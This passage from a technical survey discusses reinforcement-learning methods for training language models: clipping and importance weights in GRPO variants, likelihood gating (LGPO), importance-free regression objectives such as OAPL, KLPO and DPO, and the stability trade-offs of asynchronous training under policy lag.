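The choice of baseline seems to matter more on long tasks. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) trained agents on tasks such as navigation and web research and rewarded them for success. GRPO did much better than REINFORCE++, and a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO outscored a 7-billion-parameter one trained with REINFORCE++. *AgentGym-RL* credits a learned baseline, but GRPO doesn't have one. A more likely reason is that GRPO compares attempts at the same task, while REINFORCE++ compares attempts across a batch of easier and harder tasks.

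### Removing the weight or the clip from GRPO

In a November 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues tested the ratio's two uses separately. They first set the weight in GRPO's gradient to 1 but still used the ratio to decide which tokens to clip. They then kept the weight and removed clipping. Each run trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown for 300 steps, with verifiable rewards, two updates per batch and no KL penalty.

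Removing the weight barely affected stability and lowered the reward only slightly, but removing the clip made training unstable. DAPO and GSPO also remained stable without the weight.

Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, was stable in both tests, with a final reward of 0.74 in its usual form, 0.71 without the weight and 0.73 without the clip. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it needs the clip less because its updates are smaller. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage. However, their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, so doubling every gradient should hardly change the step. The division also puts extra emphasis on groups with nearly all right or nearly all wrong answers, which may matter more.

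*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* reports similar results, also with verifiable rewards. In tests on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, clipped training performed almost identically with and without weights, even at lags of 8 to 23 updates. REINFORCE without clipping collapsed. Widening the clip range from 0.8–1.2 to 0.4–3.0 sped up learning without destabilizing it, except when all the rollouts came from the starting model. Raising the learning rate did not give the same benefit.

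The clip also helps because it keeps the gradients for tokens whose ratios have moved the wrong way. Training with a two-sided clip that dropped these tokens progressed quickly at first but tended to collapse later. Restoring their gradients when the ratio fell below 0.4 or rose above 3 gave a better balance of speed and stability.

Zhang and colleagues removed the weight that Yu and colleagues call the update ratio, which covers only changes since the old policy. Correcting for software mismatch may still be necessary, as it was when Zheng and colleagues deliberately widened the mismatch. Removing the weight can also lower accuracy without causing a collapse, as it did for GRPO in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy*.

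### One update per batch

With only one update per batch, the recomputed ratio is 1 for every token, so clipping has no effect. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) points out that DAPO's wider upper limit cannot help here either.

Zhang and colleagues trained GRPO this way on Countdown for 800 steps. The reward rose at first and then collapsed, and the learner moved far from its starting point. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also deteriorated sharply late in the run. When a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 was added on Countdown, the reward still fell to zero at around step 900.

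They attribute the collapse to the lack of a trust region, but other runs have been stable without one. In *On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 500 steps with on-policy GRPO. They used verifiable mathematics rewards, the same learning rate as Zhang and colleagues, and no KL penalty or entropy bonus. The model scored 55.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 53.5% for a version with two updates per batch. The on-policy model also stayed closer to its starting point and kept more entropy. But the run was shorter than the one that collapsed, and the model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

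Hao and colleagues also tested a baseline meant to minimise variance. It weights each reward by the length $l_i$ of its answer:

$$b=\frac{\sum_i l_i R_i}{\sum_i l_i}.$$

If a correct answer has 100 tokens and a wrong one has 300, the baseline is 0.25 instead of the ordinary mean of 0.5. On three mathematics benchmarks, using this baseline changed single-answer accuracy by at most about half a point compared with on-policy GRPO, so it is easy to leave out.

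*GPG* (2025) reports successful training on mathematics without the ratio or the clip. When Zhang and colleagues tried a similar objective on Countdown, both runs collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps. A strong enough KL penalty stabilised training.

### Likelihood gating

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the clip with a rule that needs no old policy. Their method, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), calculates the average log-probability of an answer's tokens under the learner:

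$$\bar\ell=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

LGPO drops an answer if its mean token log-probability $\bar\ell$ is above −0.15, which corresponds to a geometric-mean token probability of about 0.86. All other answers get the ordinary policy gradient with no importance weight. For example, LGPO would drop a 100-token answer with 90 tokens at probability 0.99 and 10 at 0.4, but would keep the answer if those 10 tokens had a probability of 0.2.

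The argument for this rule starts with a small change $\delta$ in the probability $p$ of one outcome. To second order, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is $\tfrac12\sum_i(\Delta p_i)^2/p_i$. This is smallest when the other outcomes absorb the change in proportion to their probabilities, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac{\delta^2}{2}\left(\frac1p+\frac1{1-p}\right)=\frac{\delta^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

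Changing a probability by 0.01 therefore moves the policy about 13 times as far at $p=0.98$ as at $p=0.5$. LGPO gates only the high end, because sampled answers rarely have a very low average probability. Also gating the low end made no difference in a test.

However, training changes logits, and the same change in a logit moves a probability near 0 or 1 much less than one near 1/2. Raising one logit by a small amount $h$ gives $\delta\approx p(1-p)h$, so the divergence is about $p(1-p)h^2/2$. This is smallest near 0 and 1, but the argument depends on it being largest there. Zhang and colleagues respond that Adam makes update sizes largely insensitive to the size of the gradient. But Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so it doesn't increase one confident answer's share of it. The experiments are therefore better evidence for LGPO than the theorem is.

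In those experiments, LGPO remained stable through 800 steps of on-policy training on Countdown. Dropping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so it matters which answers are dropped. Applying the gate only some of the time also failed. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because a looser one caused an early collapse and a tighter one lowered the reward before training became unstable. However, the same threshold worked for both models and both tasks.

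Training also collapsed when LGPO gated only the high-probability answers with positive advantages. By contrast, *GRPODropout* (2026) improved GRPO by removing some high-probability correct answers. It kept GRPO's loss unchanged and recentred the remaining advantages. LGPO calculates advantages before gating, so dropping only answers with positive advantages makes the average of the remaining advantages negative, which may have contributed to the collapse.

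LGPO removed 24.7% of all tokens on Countdown, while GSPO's clip removed 1.6%. Almost half of the tokens LGPO removed had zero advantage and would not have affected the update. Another 45% came from below-average answers. LGPO also worked with 16 updates per batch, ending with a reward of 0.76 compared with 0.66 for GRPO, although Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to fail if the lag is large enough.

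LGPO saves a forward pass because it doesn't compute the old policy's probabilities. One epoch took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 hours with GRPO, a 15% reduction. The saving would be smaller compared with a system that reuses the probabilities recorded during sampling. With one update per batch, GRPO could skip this pass too, since its probability ratio is always 1.

LGPO and GRPO were about equally accurate. Averaged over four mathematics benchmarks, LGPO scored 26.0% and GRPO 25.5% on the 3-billion-parameter model. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the scores were 34.0% and 33.0%, but LGPO's lead came from AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. Without that benchmark, GRPO would have been ahead by 0.6 points.

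### Why the two studies disagree about clipping

The table compares the experiments in which each team removed the clip.

| | Ahmadian and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Learned from human preferences | Verifiable |
| Model | Llama 7B | Qwen2.5 3B |
| Updates per batch | 2 | 2 |
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Length | Two epochs, probably about 110 batches | 300 batches |
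| KL penalty | 0.10, in the reward | None |
| Baseline | Learned critic | Group mean, then division by standard deviation |
| Effect of removing the clip | Slightly higher reward | Instability with GRPO, none with Dr. GRPO |

The learning rate and the number of updates per batch were the same, so they cannot explain the disagreement. Run length might explain part of it. But Ahmadian and colleagues also trained Pythia models for 393 and 600 steps, and Vanilla PG, which has no clip, stayed ahead of PPO throughout.

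The KL penalty is a more likely explanation, since a strong one also stabilised Zhang and colleagues' runs without the ratio or the clip. The coefficients 0.10 and 0.001 are not directly comparable because the rewards had different scales. Dividing by the standard deviation probably matters too, since Dr. GRPO, which doesn't do this, remained stable without the clip. RLOO doesn't divide by it either. Leaving out the clip therefore looks reasonable when training on human preferences with RLOO, a KL penalty and one or two updates per batch.

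The collapse with one update per batch could also have come from a mismatch between the training and inference software, which Zhang and colleagues did not control for. They recomputed the old probabilities with the training software, so the ratio was 1 even where the inference software gave different probabilities. They discuss mismatch as related work but describe no run that used matching software or corrected for the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* reports that REINFORCE with one update per batch and no clip was stable with VeXact but collapsed with vLLM, so an inactive clip was not enough to cause collapse in those runs.

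Mismatch may not be the whole explanation. Hao and colleagues' on-policy run used the same training library, verl, and was stable, though they mention no correction for mismatch. In Yu and colleagues' formula, mismatch distorts the ratio least for high-probability tokens, yet dropping answers full of such tokens stabilised LGPO. Repeating the 800-step GRPO run with VeXact would show whether it still collapses without any mismatch.

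## Objectives that use no importance weights

With a KL penalty, the optimal policy satisfies an equation that links each answer's probability to its reward. The equation holds for every answer, so a trainer can fit the learner to it by squared error, using rollouts from any policy and no importance weights. One such method, OAPL, beat GRPO on competition mathematics with rollouts up to 50 updates old. The approach is reliable only for answers that the data cover, and its results depend on the strength of the penalty and on an estimate of each prompt's value. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same equation without new sampling and usually does worse than methods that sample during training.

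### From the optimum to a squared error

In most of these methods the KL penalty keeps the learner near the behaviour policy $\mu$, not near a frozen reference. The objective is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, and its optimum is the exponential one derived for KL penalties, with $\mu$ in place of the reference. It satisfies

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-V^*(x),\qquad V^*(x)=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big].$$

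$V^*$ is the prompt's value, the highest penalised reward that any policy can reach on that prompt. It is the same for every answer.

The policy gradient is an average over the learner's own answers, which is why rollouts from another policy need reweighting. The equation above is a separate condition on each answer, so it doesn't matter which policy produced the answer. Moving everything to one side gives a residual,

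$$d(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}-r(x,y)+V^*(x),$$

which is zero for every answer only when $\pi=\pi^*$. Squaring it and averaging over the data, whose distribution we can call $\nu$, gives the loss and its gradient:

$$L=\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\big[d(y)^2\big],\qquad \nabla L=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\big[d(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, compares this with the exact gradient of the penalised objective. For rollouts from $\mu$, the only difference apart from sign is that the exact gradient multiplies each term by the answer's importance ratio. The regression uses only the logarithm of this ratio, inside $d$. If the learner makes an answer 22,000 times as likely as $\mu$ did, importance weighting multiplies that answer's update by 22,000, whereas the residual changes by only about $10\beta$. The log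 ratio is still a sum over tokens, so it can grow in proportion to the answer's length.

Suppose a prompt has two answers, A and B. The behaviour policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively, and $\beta=1$. The value is $\log(0.8+0.2e)=0.295$. The equation gives $\log(\pi(A)/0.8)=-0.295$ and $\log(\pi(B)/0.2)=0.705$, so the optimal probabilities are 0.595 for A and 0.405 for B.

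| Learner's probability of B | Residual for A | Residual for B | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.30 | −0.70 | Raises B |
| 0.405 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.6 | −0.40 | 0.39 | Lowers B |

If the data contained 99% A and 1% B, the updates would have different sizes but would stop at the same point. An unpenalised policy gradient would keep increasing the probability of B towards 1.

### Estimating the prompt's value

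A trainer has only a few rewards per prompt and must estimate $V^*$ from them. Their average is the wrong estimate. In the example it is 0.2, and the equation would then require A to have probability 0.655 and B to have 0.445, which add up to 1.10. Training would leave B somewhere between 0.345 and 0.445, depending on how often each answer appeared in the data. Zhang shows that, in general, an error of $\varepsilon$ in the value adds $\varepsilon$ times the average score to the gradient. Off-policy, this is the same drift that a baseline causes.

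One can instead apply the definition of $V^*$ to a group of $G$ rollouts:

$$\hat V(x)=\beta\log\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}e^{r(x,y_i)/\beta}.$$

This estimate is too low on average, and with a small $\beta$ it depends heavily on rare successes. Suppose the behaviour policy solves a problem 5% of the time and $\beta=0.05$. The true value is 0.85, but a group of eight contains no correct answer 66% of the time, which makes the estimate 0.

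A trainer can also cancel the value by minimising the variance of the penalised reward $r-\beta\log(\pi/\mu)$ within the group, because at the optimum this quantity is the same for every answer. This is equivalent to using the group's average penalised reward as the value and recomputing it at every update. In the example, B's odds against A must rise by a factor of $e$, from 0.25 to 0.68, which again gives B a probability of 0.405. This method needs at least two rollouts per prompt, because the variance of one number is always zero.

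### Which updates leave the optimal policy fixed

Cao and colleagues ask which off-policy updates would leave an already optimal policy unchanged. They study updates of the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[\omega(y)\,(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\omega$ is a weight for the whole answer, $R$ is the reward with or without a KL penalty, and the baseline $b$ depends only on the prompt. Their theorem leaves two possibilities. Either $\omega$ is proportional to the importance ratio of the whole answer, or the reward includes a KL penalty and the baseline equals $V^*$.

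The main idea of the proof is short. Raising the logits of all answers in proportion to the policy's own probabilities is the only pattern of updates that cancels out. The optimal policy therefore stays fixed only if, for some constant $C$,

$$\mu(y)\,\omega(y)\,(R(y)-b)=C\,\pi^*(y)\quad\text{for every answer } y.$$

With a KL penalty, $R$ equals $V^*$ for every answer at the optimum, so setting $b=V^*$ makes the left side zero for every answer without weights. With any other baseline, $R-b$ is a nonzero constant, and $\omega$ must be proportional to $\pi^*/\mu$. Without a penalty, no baseline makes every term zero, so the only remaining option is the sequence ratio, which has high variance.

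*Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* gives an example without importance weights. Three answers have rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1, and a fixed behaviour policy samples them with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The average reward is 0.58. Each answer's logit changes at a rate equal to its sampling probability times the difference between its reward and this average, which is 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 for the second-best answer and 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042 for the best. Training therefore converges on the second-best answer because the behaviour policy samples it more often.

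The theorem gives necessary conditions. Cao and colleagues show separately that both options leave the optimum fixed, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, or that the unweighted update points in the same direction as the on-policy update during training. The optimum is also that of the penalised objective, and its reward may be far below the highest possible. The theorem covers only updates that give every token in an answer the same weight, which excludes token ratios and PPO's clipping. The paper's main text contains no experiments.

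The option without weights also assumes that the text so far and the next token fully determine the model's next input. This is true of ordinary text but not of tools with random outputs. Zhang describes a model with only one possible action, followed by a fair coin toss that determines a reward of 0 or 1. The average reward is 0.5, but with $\beta=1$ the formula gives a value of 0.62, as if the model could influence the coin.

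### Which answers the data must cover

The squared error constrains only the answers that appear in the data. Suppose a third answer, C, never appears. A loss based on the variance within a group fixes the ratio of A's probability to B's, but C could have any probability, even 90%, without increasing the loss. If the exact value were known, the equation would fix the probabilities of A and B individually and leave the remainder for C. If two answers were missing, they could still share that remainder in any proportion.

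Cao and colleagues prove a bound on the shortfall from the optimum under the variance loss. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts but grows with the mismatch between the data and the possible learner policy that the data cover least well. Lowering the baseline, as in Asymmetric REINFORCE, relaxes the requirement that the data cover all such policies well. Cao and colleagues lower it by an amount that also shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so the optimum stays approximately fixed.

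A language model's data will always omit nearly every possible answer, so in practice these methods rely on the model to generalise from the answers in the data and on new rollouts to reveal its errors.

### Group-relative REINFORCE as one regression step

REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline can itself be read as a regression. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* starts from a KL penalty towards the current learner, $\pi_{\mathrm{now}}$, and requires the penalised rewards of any two answers to be equal. The loss for a pair is

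$$(a_i-a_j)^2,\qquad a_i=r_i-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{now}}(y_i\mid x)}.$$

At the start of the update, $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{now}}$ and the log ratios are zero. The gradient of each pair is then proportional to $(r_i-r_j)(\nabla\log\pi(y_i)-\nabla\log\pi(y_j))$. Summing over all pairs and stepping downhill gives

$$\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_i\mid x),$$

up to a constant, which is the ordinary group-relative update. The derivation never says where the answers came from.

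This explains why the update can be reasonable on stale data, but not why it should keep working. REINFORCE takes one step and then moves the anchor to the new learner, so the log ratio never grows large enough to counteract the update, which is how the three-answer example goes wrong. The same paper recommends limiting each update and choosing or weighting the data deliberately, but it does not prove convergence.

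A test of weighting multiplied each answer's update by $e^{A}$, where $A$ is the advantage, to emphasise good answers. With verifiable mathematics rewards, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached a higher reward than with GRPO at a similar KL divergence from the starting model. An 8-billion-parameter model reached a higher reward than with GRPO at a lower divergence.

Keeping the anchor fixed for several steps restores the missing force. Online Policy Mirror Descent (OPMD), from the developers of Kimi, does this by adding a squared penalty to the REINFORCE loss:

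$$-\frac1G\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)\log\pi(y_i\mid x)+\frac{\beta}{2G}\sum_i\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x)}{\mu(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2.$$

*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026) shows by completing the square that a loss of this form equals the regression loss, apart from constants. OPMD uses the average reward as the prompt's value, which is accurate only when $\beta$ is large, while OAPL uses $\hat V$.

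### OAPL

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (Ritter, Oertell and colleagues, 2026) introduced Optimal Advantage-based Policy Optimization with Lagged Inference policy (OAPL). The inference software fills a buffer with groups of eight rollouts per prompt, and the learner minimises a squared error on them. After a set number of updates, the system copies the learner's weights to the inference software and empties the buffer, so each value estimate uses rollouts from only one policy.

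The loss uses the probabilities recorded by the inference software, so a single log ratio accounts for both policy lag and numerical mismatch. Unlike PPO's clipping, the loss also pulls the learner back when it has moved too far.

The mathematics experiments trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with verifiable rewards and answers of up to 16,384 tokens. OAPL's sampler received new weights every 50 updates. GRPO used rollouts at most one update old and an importance correction for software mismatch. Over three runs each, OAPL scored higher on all three competition benchmarks with one, five or ten attempts per problem. GRPO's entropy collapsed, but OAPL's did not. OAPL also remained stable when its sampler received new weights only every 100 updates.

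The result shows that fresh rollouts are not essential, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the squared error, because the two methods also differ in how they treat answer length and compute the baseline. Ritter and colleagues also tried four settings of OAPL's penalty and reported results for the best one.

For programming, Ritter and colleagues tried to match DeepCoder, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a modified GRPO. They sampled training answers only twice. The first dataset had eight answers to each training prompt, excluding prompts that the model never solved, and they trained on it for about 400 updates. The second covered 4,000 prompts. The final model matched or slightly beat DeepCoder on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, after about 200,000 rollouts. DeepCoder had used about 650,000, or 580,000 if its shorter early rollouts count as half. The final model's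 score comes from the best of four checkpoints, and Ritter and colleagues compared it with a lower figure than DeepCoder's published accuracy of 60.6%, which they could not reproduce.

They describe OAPL as 100 times more off-policy than earlier approaches, which overstates the difference. Arnal and colleagues had already trained with 250 updates between synchronisations. Lei and colleagues' MinPRO still worked at a similar lag, even though it uses importance ratios. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) tests a variant of GRPO on mathematics with 1,024 updates per sampling stage.

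*KARL* (2026) applied OAPL to large mixture-of-experts models that act as knowledge agents, and reported stable training without using importance weights, discarding rollouts or using routing replay. It also reused the same rollouts across several training runs to tune settings, which on-policy training does not allow.

### The strength of the penalty

Lowering $\beta$ lets the learner move further from a mediocre sampler but makes the value harder to estimate. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy gives the best answer 31% of the time with $\beta=0.2$, 55% with $\beta=0.1$ and 90% with $\beta=0.05$. Repeated synchronisation eases this trade-off. If every fit were exact, two rounds with $\beta=0.1$ would reach the same policy as one round with $\beta=0.05$, because each round multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^{r/\beta}$.

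Ritter and colleagues respond to the estimation problem by arguing that, with rewards of 0 and 1, $\hat V$ converges to the true value as the group grows, provided the sampler sometimes solves the problem. In their experiments, they used two coefficients, 1 for estimating the value and 0.001 in the squared error. This makes the estimate less sensitive to rare successes, but the derivation no longer holds. If half the answers are correct, the estimated value is 0.62, and reducing the squared error to zero would require making correct answers $e^{380}$ times as likely. Their total probability can at most double, so no policy can satisfy the equation for every answer.

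At these settings, OAPL is better understood as an unweighted policy gradient with a baseline above the average reward and a weak squared penalty. Arnal and colleagues found that training collapsed once the baseline reached the average. The squared penalty probably prevents this collapse in OAPL, because it eventually stops the probability of wrong answers from falling further.

OAPL's anchor moves at every synchronisation. Ritter and colleagues add no penalty for moving away from the starting model because they only want to maximise the reward. With a learned reward model, a developer would still need to limit the policy's total distance from the starting model.

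### Regression at each token

Zhang develops a version for asynchronous systems in which each prompt has only one rollout. KL-Regularized Policy Optimization (KLPO) applies the equation to each token, and its target is a small improvement on $\mu$, the policy that generated the rollout. The token's advantage under $\mu$ replaces the reward. These advantages average zero under $\mu$, so the value can be replaced with $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$ at that position, which can be computed from the next-token distributions of $\mu$ and $\pi$ alone.

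The advantages would normally require a critic. Zhang proves that the reward of the finished answer can replace them if the trainer also centres the score. The resulting update for a token is

$$(R-\beta\log\rho_t)\,(s_t-\bar s),$$

where $s_t$ is the token's score and $\bar s$ is the average score under the sampler. Without the log ratio, this is Marek and Ryabinin's score centering. The log ratio weakens the update as the learner approaches the target, much like the penalty that Bai and colleagues added, except that their penalty includes an importance weight. KLPO also remains valid when tools give random outputs.

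Zhang's method still targets an improvement on the sampler rather than on the current learner, and it compares every rollout with the exact version of the sampler that generated it. *Advantage Matching* (2026) objects to training on a sampler's advantages because importance weights can correct which answers appear in the data but leave the advantages biased.

Rollouts from different sampler versions have different targets, however. With $\beta=1$ and a reward of 1 for B, the target probability of B is 40% if the sampler gives B 20% of the time, and 64% if it gives B 40% of the time. A learner trained on rollouts from both samplers ends up between these targets, depending on the mix of old and new rollouts. OAPL avoids this by emptying its buffer. Zhang's paper is purely theoretical, with large-scale tests left to later work.

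### DPO as the fully offline case

DPO, introduced in 2023, keeps the learner near a fixed reference policy and uses the difference between the equations for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The prompt's value cancels:

$$r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Substituting the right side into the loss used to train reward models, $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, gives the DPO loss. The learner's log ratios serve as the reward, so training needs no reward model, new rollouts or value estimate.

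In the two-answer example, the optimal policy with $\beta=1$ corresponds to people choosing B over A 73% of the time. If B wins every comparison in the data, no finite difference in reward fits perfectly, and DPO keeps raising B's probability relative to A's. DPO also has the most severe form of the coverage problem, because it never collects new rollouts to show what the learner has started to produce.

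The main reason to accept an objective without importance weights is cost. *OffSeeker* (2026) used DPO to train research agents, whose online rollouts are expensive. It sampled several attempts at each task, scored them with a language model, and paired the two best with the two worst, which produced about 21,000 pairs.

### Online and offline preference training

By 2024, studies disagreed about whether preference training needed fresh samples. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared the main families of methods on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and two preference datasets. Methods that sampled from the model being trained, or that pushed down the probability of bad answers as DPO does, generally did better than methods that only imitated good answers from a fixed dataset. Doing both helped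 further.

Fresh samples helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference policy. When those answers were already likely, supervised training on a fixed dataset could be enough. Tajwar and colleagues found the advantage of fresh samples surprising because the reward model that scored them was trained on the same preference data as the offline methods.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) varied how often DPO received fresh samples. Online DPO and versions that updated the sampler at intervals all beat offline DPO, by a wide margin on mathematics with verifiable rewards and significantly on open-ended instructions judged by GPT-4o. The open-ended runs worked with intervals of 5 and 10 steps, but training with an interval of 100 was too unstable at the settings used. In online training on the verifiable tasks, answers became drastically shorter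 unless the reference model was updated along with the sampler.

*How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), an experiment on protein-structure models, suggests that online DPO's advantage over offline DPO depends on the number of scored samples. It used five random seeds and scored predictions automatically on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. With 100 scored samples, the two methods did about equally well. With 1,000, online DPO reached 0.71, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every sample budget.

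*Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) accepts that online training often works better but argues that offline methods are still worth studying, especially those that go beyond the original DPO. OAPL's programming result suggests a compromise between offline and online training, since two rounds of sampling were enough to match a model trained online. However, that experiment used verifiable rewards, and nobody has yet shown that so few rounds are enough with a reward model learned from human preferences.

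## Speed and data reuse against stability

Asynchronous training generates new rollouts while the learner updates on older ones. Recent systems complete each training step two to three times faster this way, but the learner always trains on stale data. Several methods from 2026 have trained stably on data 8 to 64 updates old, and one nearly matched the accuracy of synchronous training. Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks with verifiable rewards. In the main test on human-preference tasks, from 2024, online DPO was more robust to stale data than PPO.

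### Why asynchronous training is faster

Reinforcement learning has become expensive enough that idle hardware matters. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rose from 5% of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

A synchronous trainer waits for the slowest rollout in each batch. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, which draws lessons from 16 open-source training libraries, notes that running inference in a separate process does not remove this wait, and that copying the new weights also halts both training and inference.

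Suppose four machines generate one rollout each, and the rollouts take 1, 2, 2 and 10 minutes. The batch takes 10 minutes, so the machines are busy for 15 of the 40 available machine-minutes, or 38% of the time. An asynchronous system starts a new rollout on each machine as soon as the previous one ends, while separate machines train on the finished rollouts.

The overlap creates policy lag. If a rollout takes 10 minutes and the learner makes an update every 40 seconds, the weights that began the rollout are 15 updates old when it ends. Time in a queue adds to this lag. Making the learner twice as fast doubles the lag to 30 updates, so faster training makes the data staler.

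Group baselines make the wait longer. If 10% of rollouts are very slow, a group of eight contains at least one slow rollout 57% of the time, and the finished ones grow stale while the system waits for it.

Long rollouts often span a weight update. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* that when the weights changed mid-rollout, the model became less certain about the next token and importance ratios moved further from 1.

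### Throughput and sample efficiency

Throughput, the number of updates a system makes per hour, can rise while sample efficiency falls. In the following invented example, two runs each use 512 rollouts per update.

| | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
|---|---|---|
| Updates per hour | 40 | 96 |
| Updates needed to reach the target accuracy | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Rollouts needed | 512,000 | 768,000 |
| Hours needed | 25.0 | 15.6 |

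The asynchronous run makes a third less progress per rollout but finishes 1.6 times as fast. Each update is 2.4 times as fast, but the run needs 1.5 times as many of them, and 2.4 / 1.5 = 1.6. The asynchronous run would be slower if it needed more than 2,400 updates. It could also be the worse choice if each rollout were expensive, for example because a person had to judge it.

Developers mostly publish throughput figures. In June 2025, Ant Ling's *AReaL*, an open-source asynchronous system for tasks such as mathematics and coding, was 2.77 times faster than synchronous systems, and its developers reported equal or better training performance. A speed-up per step means little without comparable training performance, because extra speed can't make up for stale data if they lower the maximum accuracy that training can reach.

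### The early test on human preferences

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, studied how much lag preference training could tolerate. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using a learned reward model, and scored the summaries with a larger reward model that stood in for human judges. They controlled the lag by generating enough rollouts at once for several updates and varying the number of updates.

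PPO's results worsened as the lag grew. Online DPO, which samples new pairs of answers from the learner during training, kept much more of its performance than PPO or REINFORCE Leave-One-Out. Larger learners tolerated lag better, but a larger reward model did not help.

The shape of the DPO loss may explain part of this tolerance for stale data. Once the learner strongly prefers the better answer of a pair, the gradient from that pair shrinks, so a stale pair cannot keep pushing the learner in the same direction. However, a later study of online DPO on open-ended instructions found training too unstable when the sampler received new weights only every 100 steps.

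Noukhovitch and colleagues then ran generation and training in parallel. The 2.8-billion-parameter model matched the synchronous result while training 25% faster. A chatbot built from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained about 40% faster, again with no loss of quality. On grade-school mathematics with verifiable rewards, training was about 70% faster. These speed-ups are smaller than those of 2026, probably because the answers were short, which left less waiting to remove.

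### One rollout per prompt with a critic

Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, sample one rollout per prompt to avoid waiting for a group of rollouts to finish. Their method, SAO, needs a critic to supply the baseline because it has no other answers to the same prompt for comparison.

SAO computes the importance ratio directly from the probabilities that the inference software recorded. Decoupled PPO also needs the probabilities under an intermediate policy, which *A-3PO* (Li, Wu and Shen, 2026) approximates from staleness to avoid a pass through the network. Hou and colleagues drop the intermediate policy because several versions of the model may have generated parts of one rollout, and the system would have to store every version.

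SAO then masks every token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range, whatever the sign of its advantage. The range was 0.7 to 6 for mathematics and 0.2 to 4 for programming. PPO would train on a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 10 at ten times the normal weight, but SAO leaves it out of the update.

The critic gets two updates for each policy update. Its attention layers stay frozen because training them produced very large gradients. The advantage calculation skips any text in a rollout that a tool returned, since the model did not write it. Instead, it compares the critic's value at the end of one of the model's messages with its value at the start of the next.

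Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model to solve mathematics problems with Python, a task with checkable answers. The table gives accuracy on two competition benchmarks.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 |
| GRPO, before it collapsed | 84.2 | 54.8 |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
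| SAO, one critic update per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO, whole critic trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| Average of recent rewards instead of a critic | 79.8 | 55.3 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps. Adding the mask stabilized it and accounts for most of the gain, while switching to single rollouts with a critic added about 4 points. On SWE-bench Verified, the model solved 23.0% of problems before this training, 27.0% after GRPO with the mask, and 29.8% after SAO. Hou and colleagues report neither the lag nor the speed-up, so the results show that SAO worked in asynchronous training but not how much staleness it can tolerate.

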